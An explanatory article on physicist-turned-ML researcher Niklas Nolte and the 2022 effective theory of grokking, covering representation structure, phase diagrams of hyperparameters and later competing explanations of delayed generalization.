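# Niklas Nolte and the effective theory of grokking

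## Niklas Nolte and the puzzle of grokking

Niklas Nolte is a machine learning researcher who trained as a particle physicist. Some of Nolte's work deals with grokking, an odd behaviour in which a neural network fits its training examples perfectly but does no better than chance on others, then starts to get those right too after much more training. Nolte was the third of six authors on *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni et al., 2022), which traced the late improvement to the geometry of the vectors that represent the inputs inside the network and described that geometry with tools from theoretical physics.

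### From collision data to language models

Nolte first worked on selecting data at LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Protons collide there far more often than anyone can record, so a filter called the trigger selects which collisions to keep as they happen. In *Core software aspects for the LHCb upgrade*, a talk at a computing workshop, Nolte (2019) explained that the upgrade would remove the trigger's hardware stage and leave software to process 30 million collisions a second. Most of the talk is about making old code fast enough for this, partly through a new scheduler, the program that determines when each calculation runs. The scheduler treats each collision event as a self-contained task, so that processors need not wait for each other, and runs through a flat list of steps in a fixed order. In a mock trigger with 1,000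 selections, it reduced performance by less than 2%.

Nolte also worked with two CERN colleagues on how physicists specify what the trigger selects. Matev, Nolte and Pearce (2019) presented a system for configuring it in Python. *Configuration and scheduling of the LHCb trigger application* (2020) gives the load on the trigger's final stage as 100 gigabytes of input a second, with thousands of separate selections. Nolte's thesis, *A selection framework for LHCb's upgrade trigger*, is also from 2020, and dblp's bibliography entry for him lists Dortmund as the university.

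By 2022 Nolte was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the physics department and its Institute for AI and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI). Nolte continued to work on the trigger there. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, by Albrecht, Ciezarek and colleagues, describes the algorithm that picks out decays of beauty particles and lists Nolte as a co-author at MIT. But from the end of 2021 nearly everything that dblp lists under Nolte's name is machine learning, often written with two MIT colleagues, Ouail Kitouni and Mike Williams. With them Nolte designed monotonic networks, whose output can only rise when a chosen input rises, and LHCb later built such networks into its trigger.

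DPG's *Trigger+DAQ 3* (2024), a session programme from a German physics conference, lists Nolte at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. IAIFI's undated *Alumni* page also places Nolte at Meta. The latest dated evidence is from August 2, 2025, when *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, by Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), listed FAIR at Meta as the affiliation of all five authors, including Nolte. Papers from the Meta years include work on attacks on a form of encryption, scattering amplitudes in particle theory, and faster text generation.

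Few of Nolte's personal opinions are on record. Nolte gave the 2019 talk alone, but on behalf of the LHCb collaboration, and it covers only software. Nolte's known views on neural networks come from joint papers, some with Nolte as first author. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams justify their design partly by interpretability and fairness. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues hope that a different training objective will improve long-term planning. Nolte's recorded views on grokking and its connection to AI safety all appear in work co-written with five people then at MIT: Ziming Liu (the first author), Kitouni, Eric J. Michaud, Max Tegmark and Williams.

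### A network that learns late

The puzzle came from OpenAI, where Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One example is addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The researchers randomly chose a fraction of the entries as training data, which the network learns from, and kept the rest as validation data. Because the network never learns from the validation data, its score on them shows whether it has found a rule or only stored answers. A network generalizes if it does well on the validation data, and has overfitted, or memorized, if it does well only on the training data.

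The network receives each number as a bare symbol, without the digits people use to write it, so nothing marks 4 as closer to 5 than to 80. It must learn whatever order the numbers have from the equations in which they occur. It does so through embeddings, vectors (lists of numbers) that each stand for one symbol. Embeddings start out random and change during training. The rest of the network, which Liu and colleagues call the decoder, turns the embeddings of the two inputs into an answer.

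Training goes in steps. At each one the optimizer, the program that adjusts the network, measures the error on some training examples (the loss) and nudges every weight, meaning every adjustable number in the network, in a direction that should reduce it. In a simplified form that covers the setting used by Power and colleagues, the update of a weight w is

w ← w − η(g + λw)

Here g is the correction that the optimizer computes from the examples. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the examples. In most of their experiments η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so each step shrank every weight by 0.1% before any correction from the data. Without corrections from the data, a weight would lose half its size in about 700 steps. Settings such as η and λ, which the researcher chooses and training does not change, are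 called hyperparameters.

The best-known run in the paper used division modulo 97 instead of addition. (Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b on the 97-hour clock.) Half of the table was training data. The network was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights besides the embeddings. It answered the training entries almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. For the next 99,000 steps, its accuracy on the validation entries was hardly better than chance. That accuracy came close to perfect only as training approached a million steps.

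The validation loss rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, and only then began to fall. A rising validation loss is the textbook sign of overfitting and would normally be a reason to stop training. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

The OpenAI paper sets no limit on how late generalization can come. Liu and colleagues count a network as grokking if it passes 90% accuracy on both the training and the validation data within 100,000 steps, with at least 1,000 steps between the two events. By that rule the famous division run would be classed as memorization, since its validation accuracy had barely moved by step 100,000. The cut-off is a convention for sorting large numbers of short runs, and some of the runs it classes as memorization might have generalized with longer training.

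Power and colleagues also made the division run extreme on purpose. They turned off weight decay and raised the training limit to a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. The delay varies considerably elsewhere in the paper, and three of their findings matter for any theory of the delay.

- Less data means a longer wait. For the table that combines permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in training, taking away a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Compounded over five such cuts, that makes the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data the training and validation curves ran close together, and there was little delay to explain.
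- Weight decay helped more than anything else they tried. It more than halved the data that a network needed, compared with most other changes to the training method. The learning rate had to fall within a fairly narrow window, about a factor of ten, for generalization to happen at all.
- Some tables defeated the network. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 it never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the entries to learn from.

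Power and colleagues also plotted the vectors that a trained network's output layer held for each symbol. In modular addition, the vectors sometimes lay along a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. The pattern was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. They offered this as a source of intuition but did not build an explanation on it.

### Three questions and short answers

Liu and colleagues tried to build an effective theory of grokking. They broke the puzzle into three questions and centred each answer on the learned representation, meaning the full set of embeddings and the shape they form.

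The most basic question is why such a network generalizes at all. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights could get every training entry right and still fill in the blanks in countless ways. Nolte and his coauthors argue that the network generalizes when its embeddings take on a structure that fits the task. If two sums with the same answer land on the same point inside the network, training on one also determines the network's answer to the other. They describe this structure in terms of parallelograms among the embeddings. In a simplified network that adds the two embeddings before decoding them, they can count the unseen sums whose answers the parallelograms determine, and this count matches the measured accuracy well.

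The evidence is weaker for a real transformer. Nolte and his coauthors plotted its embeddings for addition modulo 53 along the two directions of greatest variation. The plot showed no order while the network could answer only its training examples, but the numbers had formed a circle by the time validation accuracy was perfect. This timing suggests a link between structure and generalization but doesn't establish one. They concede that any such projection can miss existing structure, which makes it hard to show that generalization happens *only* when structure is present.

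In Liu and colleagues' theory, training time diverges, or grows without limit, as the training set shrinks towards a critical size, which is the smallest amount of data that can determine the right structure. With less data, the training equations leave the embeddings some freedom that further training cannot remove. This goes further than the OpenAI results, where training time rose steeply in a pattern that Power and colleagues described as exponential, because an exponential rise need not diverge at any finite size. The MIT paper adds the claim that training time diverges at a size that can be calculated, and this is the part of the theory most open to a numerical test.

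Whether generalization is delayed depends on the hyperparameters. Grokking occurs at settings between those that produce "comprehension", where a network learns training and validation data at nearly the same time, and those that produce "memorization", where it never generalizes within the allotted steps. Better settings remove the delay. On this view, grokking is a symptom of poor tuning, in which the decoder learns to fit the training data faster than the embeddings become organized. The OpenAI experiments partly support this, because weight decay made generalization easier and the most dramatic delay came from a run without it. They do not show that the difference in learning speed causes grokking, and later work disputes that explanation.

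### What the theory is for

Liu and colleagues aim to explain more than arithmetic tables, and describe the paper as a step towards a "statistical physics of deep learning". Statistical physics explains the temperature and pressure of a gas by the motion of its molecules, without tracking each molecule. They similarly want to connect the "microphysics" of a network, the movement of its weights and embeddings during training, to the "thermodynamics" of how the whole model behaves. Their theory of the embeddings is meant to describe the microphysics, and their map of hyperparameter settings is meant to describe the thermodynamics. They cite related work at Anthropic that connected a sudden drop in a language model's loss with the formation of induction heads, a mechanism inside the network.

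The paper's conclusion ends with safety. Nolte and his coauthors write that work of this kind, if it succeeds, could make models "more transparent and predictable", which they call crucial to ensuring the safety of advanced AI. Two of the works they cite for this are about surprise: a study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues of predictability in large generative models, and an essay in which Jacob Steinhardt argues that future systems will differ in kind from present ones. Grokking is relevant to this concern because, until about step 100,000 of the division run, every ordinary measurement suggested that the network had memorized its data and would do nothing more, which was a poor guide to what came next. A theory that let researchers detect the coming change from the embeddings, or predict how much data would bring it about, would be a small example of the foresight they have in mind.

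Still, Liu and colleagues argue for this benefit in a single conditional sentence and run no experiment on it. The predictions they do test concern small networks, and they call their evidence beyond the simplified model preliminary. It is also unclear how often grokking happens when nobody is trying to produce it. They did obtain it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which showed that grokking does not require arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, three of the six, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), went on to "induce" it, as they put it, on tasks involving images, language and molecules.

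## How structured representations produce generalization

Most of the theory is about the simplified network that adds two embeddings before decoding them, which Liu and colleagues call the toy model. With a plain feed-forward network as its decoder, it turns two symbols a and b into an answer:

(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b)

The task is ordinary addition, not modular addition. Since a + b and b + a count as one sum, a table of p numbers has p(p + 1)/2 entries. The targets are class labels or fixed random vectors, which also contain no information about the numbers' order.

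### Parallelograms

Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training data and 5 + 9 is not. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs. A decoder that has learned the answer 14 for 6 + 8 therefore also gives 14 for 5 + 9. With this equality, the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, with E_5 and E_9 at opposite corners. A number can also pair with itself, as in E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1, which puts E_1 halfway between E_0 and E_2.

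A wrong parallelogram, such as E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_7, would force the decoder to give one answer to sums that need two. Liu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen among the training sums once the training loss is zero. Their representation quality index (RQI) counts the correct parallelograms, those with i + j = m + n:

RQI = correct parallelograms present ÷ correct parallelograms possible

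Random embeddings almost always score 0. Embeddings spaced evenly along a straight line score 1.

Some parallelograms follow from others, so a few training examples can determine how all the embeddings are arranged. For the numbers 0 to 5, which have 21 sums, Liu and colleagues list eight training sums that force all six embeddings onto an evenly spaced line. (The list contains 2 + 4 twice, so seven are enough.) Even a perfect line does not guarantee correct answers. Those seven sums have totals of 2, 4 and 6, and the only other sum with one of these totals is 2 + 2. A network trained on them could reach an RQI of 1 and still have no basis for answering 5 + 5, since no training example had the answer 10. The MIT group's predicted accuracy therefore counts an unseen sum as correct only if its embeddings add up to the same point as those of a training sum with the same total.

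### The effective loss

To describe how parallelograms form, Liu and colleagues leave out the decoder and assume that the embeddings move downhill on a simpler quantity, the effective loss:

ℓ_eff = mean of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ_k |E_k|²

The mean is taken over every pair of training sums with the same total, and it measures how far their parallelograms are from closing. The denominator is the total squared length of the embeddings. Dividing by it keeps that total constant and removes any gain from shrinking the embeddings, which could otherwise satisfy every equation by shrinking to zero.

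The numerator is quadratic, so the resulting motion is linear. If R is the list of embeddings,

dR/dt = −HR

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the numerator, divided by the total squared length. (The full gradient has another term, but it only stretches all the embeddings by a common factor.) Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of displacement that decays as e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching an evenly spaced line breaks no parallelogram. The next smallest, λ₃, is the grokking rate. It belongs to the flaw that takes longest to disappear, and at a learning rate η that flaw shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, in

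1/(λ₃η) steps.

If λ₃ is zero as well, the training data leave some flaw that never shrinks.

### Four numbers, ten sums

The numbers 0 to 3 have ten sums and three possible parallelograms:

- E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1
- E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2
- E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2

Liu and colleagues use this case to show which partial structures a network can learn. The rates and step counts below were calculated for this reference, using a total squared length of 4 and a learning rate of 0.001.

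If 1 + 2 is held out, the other nine sums still include two pairs with equal totals, 0 + 2 with 1 + 1 and 1 + 3 with 2 + 2. These pairs give the equations E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 and E_1 + E_3 = 2E_2. Adding the equations and cancelling gives E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2. The decoder therefore receives the same input for 1 + 2 as for 0 + 3, whose answer it has already learned.

The coefficients of the two equations are (1, −2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −2, 1). H is the sum of their outer products divided by 4, and its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The slow pattern, with rate 0.5, moves 0 and 3 in one direction and 1 and 2 in the other. This is the error that separates 1 + 2 from 0 + 3, so the point needed for the unseen sum is the last to reach its correct position.

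| Training sums | Eigenvalues after the two zeros | Grokking rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1, 1.67 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All except 1 + 2 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| All except 1 + 2 and 2 + 2 | 0, 3 | 0 | Never |

Without 2 + 2, only the equation E_0 + E_2 = 2E_1 remains. It doesn't constrain the position of 3, so no amount of training makes the line form. The predicted time jumps from 2,000 steps to infinity. Any finite table has a jump like this, because it has finitely many training sets and therefore a smallest rate above zero. A smooth divergence can appear only in an average over many random training sets or in the limit of large tables.

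### Tests on small networks

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on ten numbers, which have 55 pairwise sums. They calculated how likely a random training set is to determine the line completely. This probability rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of the data, or 22 sums. In trained networks, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 changed abruptly at the same training set size.

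A rough count, not in the paper, explains the 40% threshold. Determining ten embeddings, with two free choices, takes eight independent equations. If k training sums have the same total, they provide k − 1 equations. Twenty-two random sums have about 14 different totals, so they provide about eight equations. The threshold depends on the size of the table, and by the same count it is below 10% for fifty numbers. The MIT group says its 40% agrees with the OpenAI results, but those came from other operations and mostly from much larger tables, so the resemblance is weak support.

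The theory predicts training time only qualitatively. More data shortens training in both theory and experiment, but the step counts differ, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the theory's omission of the decoder. With one-dimensional embeddings, the theory and the network follow similar paths and settle on the line after about 3/(λ₃η) steps, when the slowest-shrinking flaw has fallen to 5% of its original size. The close match between predicted and measured accuracy also comes from this setting, which is an easy test because a decoder that receives a single number has little other information to use. For permutations of three objects, the predicted accuracy was only a lower bound, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the networks must have some further way to generalize.

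Later work tested whether structure causes generalization by changing the embeddings directly. In *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), networks that started with embeddings made of sines and cosines memorized and generalized addition modulo 113 at the same time, while networks with structureless inputs generalized after the usual delay. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), freezing the embedding layer suppressed grokking. The structureless inputs in the first experiment were also fixed, but those networks still generalized. Their first layer of weights can serve as an embedding table, so the structure does not have to form in a designated embedding layer.

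### How far the premises hold

Zero training loss is a stronger assumption than the argument needs. A parallelogram can pass on an answer as long as the training answers are correct, and a classifier can get them right while its loss is well above zero. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen in advance. Within it, every network answered all its training sums correctly and its loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to over 90%. Their optimizer takes steps of fixed length, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. Zero loss matters more for how parallelograms form, because only identical outputs force two sums onto exactly the same point.

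That same step requires a decoder that never maps two points to one answer. Ordinary classifiers instead assign a whole region to each answer, and a flexible one can give scattered points the same label, which amounts to memorizing them. Liu and colleagues reply that the assumption describes an ideal model, whose RQI and accuracy are upper limits for real ones. Their trained networks stayed within these limits but were "usually far from being ideal". The critical training set size is therefore the amount of data that could be enough, and a particular network may need more.

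The theory's most awkward premise is that the decoder learns very slowly. Liu and colleagues derive the effective loss from the real loss only for a linear decoder whose learning rate approaches zero. Such a decoder cannot bring the training loss to zero, yet in a grokking run the decoder fits the training data early.

Two of the six, with a new first author, tried to relax this assumption in *GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024). They gave the decoder its own learning rate and fed it the two embeddings side by side instead of their sum. Two embeddings that belong together then attract each other as if joined by a spring, and the attraction weakens as the decoder learns. If it weakens too soon, the embeddings never meet and the network memorizes. However, the decoder is still linear near each pair, and the tasks are yes-or-no relations in which embeddings form clusters, so the work doesn't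 extend to parallelograms or RQI. The experiments also match the theory less neatly than the paper suggests, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, while the reported experimental limit is on their product.

*GenEFT* offers a more general account of the critical training set size. One yes-or-no example carries at most one bit, so a relation that takes b bits to specify needs at least b examples. For "equal modulo 3" among 30 numbers, b is about 48, while the full table has 900 entries. Networks needed more than this minimum, partly because the examples contain overlapping information.

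Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, made the opposite assumption, that the decoder learns so fast that it is always optimal for the current embeddings. This gave an objective function for the embedding layer of a two-layer network, and simulated training with it reproduced both the late generalization and the circles. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that the output weights settle into a plane first. The corrections that reach the embeddings then all lie in that plane, and weight decay removes the parts of the embeddings outside it. At least for modular addition, a slow decoder looks like the wrong limit to assume.

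**Built-in addition** is easier to defend. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that any function of two inputs that ignores their order has the form ρ(φ(a) + φ(b)), where φ corresponds to the embedding and ρ to the decoder. They add that every finite commutative group is built from modular addition. Taking logarithms, for instance, turns multiplication into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime this way. It represents each number as a power of a fixed base and adds the exponents. For operations where order matters, such as combining permutations, the MIT group replaced vectors with matrices and built in matrix multiplication instead of addition. Deducing a new parallelogram then takes three known ones, rather than the two needed with addition.

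Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RQI can miss structure that a decoder can use. In a space of many dimensions, the embeddings may form a perfect line along one direction and be random along all the others. The RQI is then close to 0, but a decoder that ignores the random directions generalizes well. They leave a measure that accounts for the decoder to future work. The nearest substitute among later studies is a test by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, who fitted a separate linear readout to a network's internal features, using only the training sums. The readout passed 90% accuracy on unseen sums more than 3,000 steps before the network did. This test shows that usable structure is present, but not what shape it has.

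### What the circle is for

The premise of Euclidean distance fails for modular addition. If all sums with the same answer had to land on one point, the step from each number to the next would be the same vector, including the step from the last number back to the first. Together these steps return to the starting point, so the vector would have to be zero and all the numbers would coincide. No useful set of embeddings can therefore satisfy every parallelogram, and a circle has an RQI below 1. Liu and colleagues saw part of this problem, noting that their decoder for modular addition divides the plane into slices like a pizza. They suggested measuring distance by the decoder's output, so that points in the same slice count as close.

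As evidence that the theory extends to transformers, Nolte and his coauthors point to the circle that appeared in the 256-dimensional embeddings of a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. When they kept only the first few principal components of the final embeddings, the network still reached 99% accuracy. This shows that the network used the low-dimensional structure, but not what it computed with it.

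Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Its embeddings held the sines and cosines of each number at five main frequencies, in effect five circles with the numbers in different orders. The later layers multiplied these values, using the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

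and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to adding the two angles. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to chance, and removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and described another that uses the same circle. In the Pizza method, the network averages the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

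The network averages the positions of a and b on a circle. The sum a + b determines which line through the centre their average lies on, and the difference a − b determines how far along that line it is. Pairs with the same answer share a line rather than a point, so the decoder finds the answer by identifying which slice of the circle contains the average. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre, where the slices meet and errors are likely. The network compensates by using several circles. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy, and three gave 91%.

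Nolte shares this reading. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), a paper mainly about nuclear data, describes the modular addition network as finding the midpoint of two embeddings and giving the label of the slice that contains it. This procedure, the Pizza method, keeps the toy model's central idea that adding embeddings brings related sums together, but not the exact parallelograms from which the effective loss and its threshold follow.

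Whether the Clock occurs at all is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks, including a design that adds the embeddings directly, as the toy model does. That design and the transformers thought to use the Clock and Pizza all produced nearly the same filled disc in their first layer, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally. A design that received the embeddings side by side formed a torus instead, and the disc is a flattened version of that torus. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe how several circles work together. Each group of neurons responds to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth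 one, and the groups together identify the answer.

A circle isn't necessary for generalization either. Zhong and colleagues classed only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy as circular by a strict measure, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and how those networks work is largely unexplained.

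Researchers understand better than they did in 2022 why embeddings sometimes form a circle. The original effective loss only pulls together sums with the same total. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, added repulsion between sums with different answers and a force that lines sums up with the centre. Particles following these rules formed the same circles and grids as the embeddings of a small network. In networks without circles, accuracy was lower when the grid had more flaws, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.92. Tan and colleagues attribute the preference for a circle to weight decay. Spreading 97 answers as far apart as possible takes 96 dimensions and separates them only slightly better than a circle does in two, so even mild weight decay favours the circle. Their analysis starts from output weights that already lie in a plane, whereas those in the network Nanda and colleagues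 studied used ten dimensions, two for each frequency.

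## Four phases of learning and the dispute over the delay

Grokking involves both the time a network takes to fit its training data and the time it takes to generalize. The effective loss describes only the time to generalize, because it leaves out the decoder, which does most of the fitting. Nolte and his coauthors therefore base their account of the delay between fitting and generalizing on experiments, in which they trained networks at many hyperparameter settings and sorted each run into one of four phases.

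| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Confusion | No | No | Not applicable |

The 1,000-step delay that separates comprehension from grokking is a chosen cut-off, and it does not depend on how long the fitting took. A network that fits at step 100 and generalizes at step 1,000 counts as comprehension, even though generalizing took ten times as long as fitting. A network that fits at step 20,000 and generalizes at step 21,500 counts as grokking, so training that is merely slow throughout can be classified as grokking.

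### A race between embeddings and decoder

The proposed cause of the delay is a race between the embeddings and the decoder, which learn at the same time. Changes in either can reduce the training error. A decoder that learns quickly and has enough capacity can fit the training sums while the embeddings are still disordered, so the network memorizes its data before any structure forms.

For addition, Liu and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 9, with 45 of the 55 sums as training data. That is about twice the critical training set size, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures. They gave the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates and varied both between 0.00001 and 0.01. The model reached comprehension only when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. With fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, it still generalized, but late, because the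 decoder took so long to train. When the embeddings were slow and the decoder was fast, the model memorized the training data.

They then fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. When the decoder's learning rate was high, models with little weight decay memorized the training data, and models with heavy weight decay could not fit it. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorization. The same arrangement appeared for S3, the group of six ways to rearrange three objects, with 24 of its 36 table entries as training data. These maps are rough because the validation sets held only 10 sums for addition and 12 entries for S3, so a single answer could move a run across the 90% accuracy threshold.

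A smaller experiment with the numbers 0 to 3 gives more direct evidence on whether a fast decoder prevents structure from forming, which accuracy alone does not show. The embeddings formed fewer parallelograms when the decoder's learning rate was ten times theirs than when the ratio was reversed. One would expect this from the later *GenEFT*, where the attraction between embeddings weakens as the decoder learns.

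### Dropout, MNIST and the charge of bad tuning

A transformer learning addition modulo 53 grokked when its embeddings and decoder had the same training settings. Nolte and his coauthors then added dropout, which randomly switches off part of the decoder at each training step. With strong dropout, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps, so by definition it did not grok. Weight decay on the decoder also sped up generalization considerably, though it had not done so in the toy model. Both results fit the race explanation, because dropout and weight decay hold the decoder back. They also fit most of the rival explanations, because both methods discourage memorization regardless of the embeddings.

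For MNIST, the researchers had to create the delay. They cut the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant greater than one. They lowered the validation threshold from 90% to 60%. An image network has no obvious border between embeddings and decoder, so they treated the last layer as the decoder and varied its learning rate. All four phases appeared, but memorization occurred where the learning rate and weight decay were both low, whereas in the toy model it occurred when the decoder learned fast. Low values of both make the weights shrink slowly, so the MNIST networks more likely memorized because their weights had not shrunk enough when training ended.

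Nolte and his coauthors infer from these maps that grokking seems to stem from "improperly tuned hyperparameters". This holds up well as practical advice, since they found changes that removed the delay in each setup, but it is incomplete as an explanation. The OpenAI experiments showed that more data can shorten the delay with the same hyperparameters, and standard initial weights produce grokking in modular addition but not on MNIST. So whether a hyperparameter is badly tuned depends on the task and the data, and a theory of the delay has to explain how it depends on them.

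### Weight norm, efficiency and lazy training

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues shifted the explanation to the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights. They argue that networks generalize best when the norm lies in a middle range. Above this range, many sets of weights fit the training data without generalizing. A network there fits its data quickly and must then wait for weight decay to shrink its weights. If the norm has to fall from w₀ to w_c, the wait is

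t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) ÷ γ

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Halving γ should double the delay, and this inverse relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. The decisive experiment was to stop the norm from changing. With the norm held at 0.8 times its usual initial value, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished.

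Representations are still central to this account of arithmetic. A decoder must learn on the order of p² sums when the embeddings are disordered, but only about p answers when they are ordered. Disordered embeddings therefore require larger weights, which are too large for good generalization once order appears. The account's weak point is the claim that weight norm causes the delay in generalization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls this causal link unclear, although the correlation is widely observed. The OpenAI division run also generalized without weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that training can implicitly favor smaller weights, and they also saw a delay without weight decay in a network that predicted properties of molecules.

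Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why weight decay should favour generalization. They use "circuit" to mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers, and call a circuit efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. Memorizing needs larger weights with every added example, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical training set size the rule is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The delay arises because the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes.

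From this they predicted that grokking could run backwards. They trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the omitted entries fell almost to zero, an effect they named ungrokking. The strength of weight decay did not change the critical size. They also found semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy, in at least 6 of 200 runs with training sets near the critical size.

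Varma and colleagues object that the 2022 theory cannot explain semi-grokking. This is only partly fair, since a training set can determine some parallelograms and not others, which would give intermediate accuracy. Ungrokking is a more serious problem for the theory. Taking sums out of the training set removes some of the theory's equations but leaves the rest satisfied, so the effective loss stays at zero and the theory predicts no change to the finished structure. Something the theory omits must therefore destroy the network's ability to generalize. Circuit efficiency, however, does not explain why the general rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues list this as an open puzzle, and the race between embeddings and decoder is one possible answer.

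Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offered another. In lazy training, a network's internal features hardly change, and it behaves like a linear model built on the features it started with. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs under three conditions:

- The network starts in the lazy regime.
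- Its initial features suit the task poorly.
- The training set is large enough for eventual generalization, but not so large that test loss follows training loss throughout.

Adjusting how lazy the network was at the start could induce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, on MNIST and in modular addition. This explanation keeps the 2022 idea that useful representations form late, but attributes the delay to the network's starting point. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports it with a formal analysis in which a fast phase leads to the lazy solution and a slow phase leads to the rich one. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialization, which is close to the criticism that it results from bad tuning.

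### Grokking without a representation to learn

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization in models that are not neural networks. One was a linear regression with two training points and four input features, three of them spurious. They started the model with nearly all its weight on the spurious features. It soon classified both training points correctly, but its validation accuracy caught up only after about 2,000 passes through the data. They also found the delay in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. When they removed the penalty on complexity, neither kind of model grokked.

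A linear model with fixed features has no representation to learn, so slow representation learning cannot be necessary for every case of grokking. The regression is contrived, as Miller and colleagues accept, and validation accuracy did not always reach 100%. The Gaussian processes are a less clear counterexample, because tuning one changes which inputs count as similar. Miller and colleagues do not reject the 2022 findings. They regard ordered embeddings as a simple solution that is hard to reach, and they attribute the delay to the time a complexity penalty needs to move the model there.

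### Two speeds of learning

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) returned to the race in a different form in *Two Speeds of Learning*, splitting networks at the last layer. They call this layer the readout and everything before it the encoder, which produces the representation. Liu and colleagues had made their 2022 split just after the embeddings, so much of what they called the decoder is part of the encoder in the 2026 paper.

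They judge the representation separately from the readout by projecting the network's internal vectors into randomly chosen lower-dimensional spaces. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means a better representation. They track it in plain networks and transformers on three tasks: modular addition, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, where the answer depends on 3 of 40 input bits.

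About 20–80% of the critical dimension's total fall on the training data, and about 5–50% of its fall on the test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. The features were therefore already changing by then. Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was typically largest after training accuracy became perfect and before test accuracy began its late rise. It shrank as the networks generalized, and it was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

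These measurements are evidence against a strict version of the lazy account, although 5% is not far from what that version predicts. They broadly match the 2022 picture, because the representation improves slowly while another part of the network quickly fits the training data. They do not show that the fast part *holds back* the slow one. To show that, Chou and colleagues would have had to change only the speed of the readout and observe the effect on the representation.

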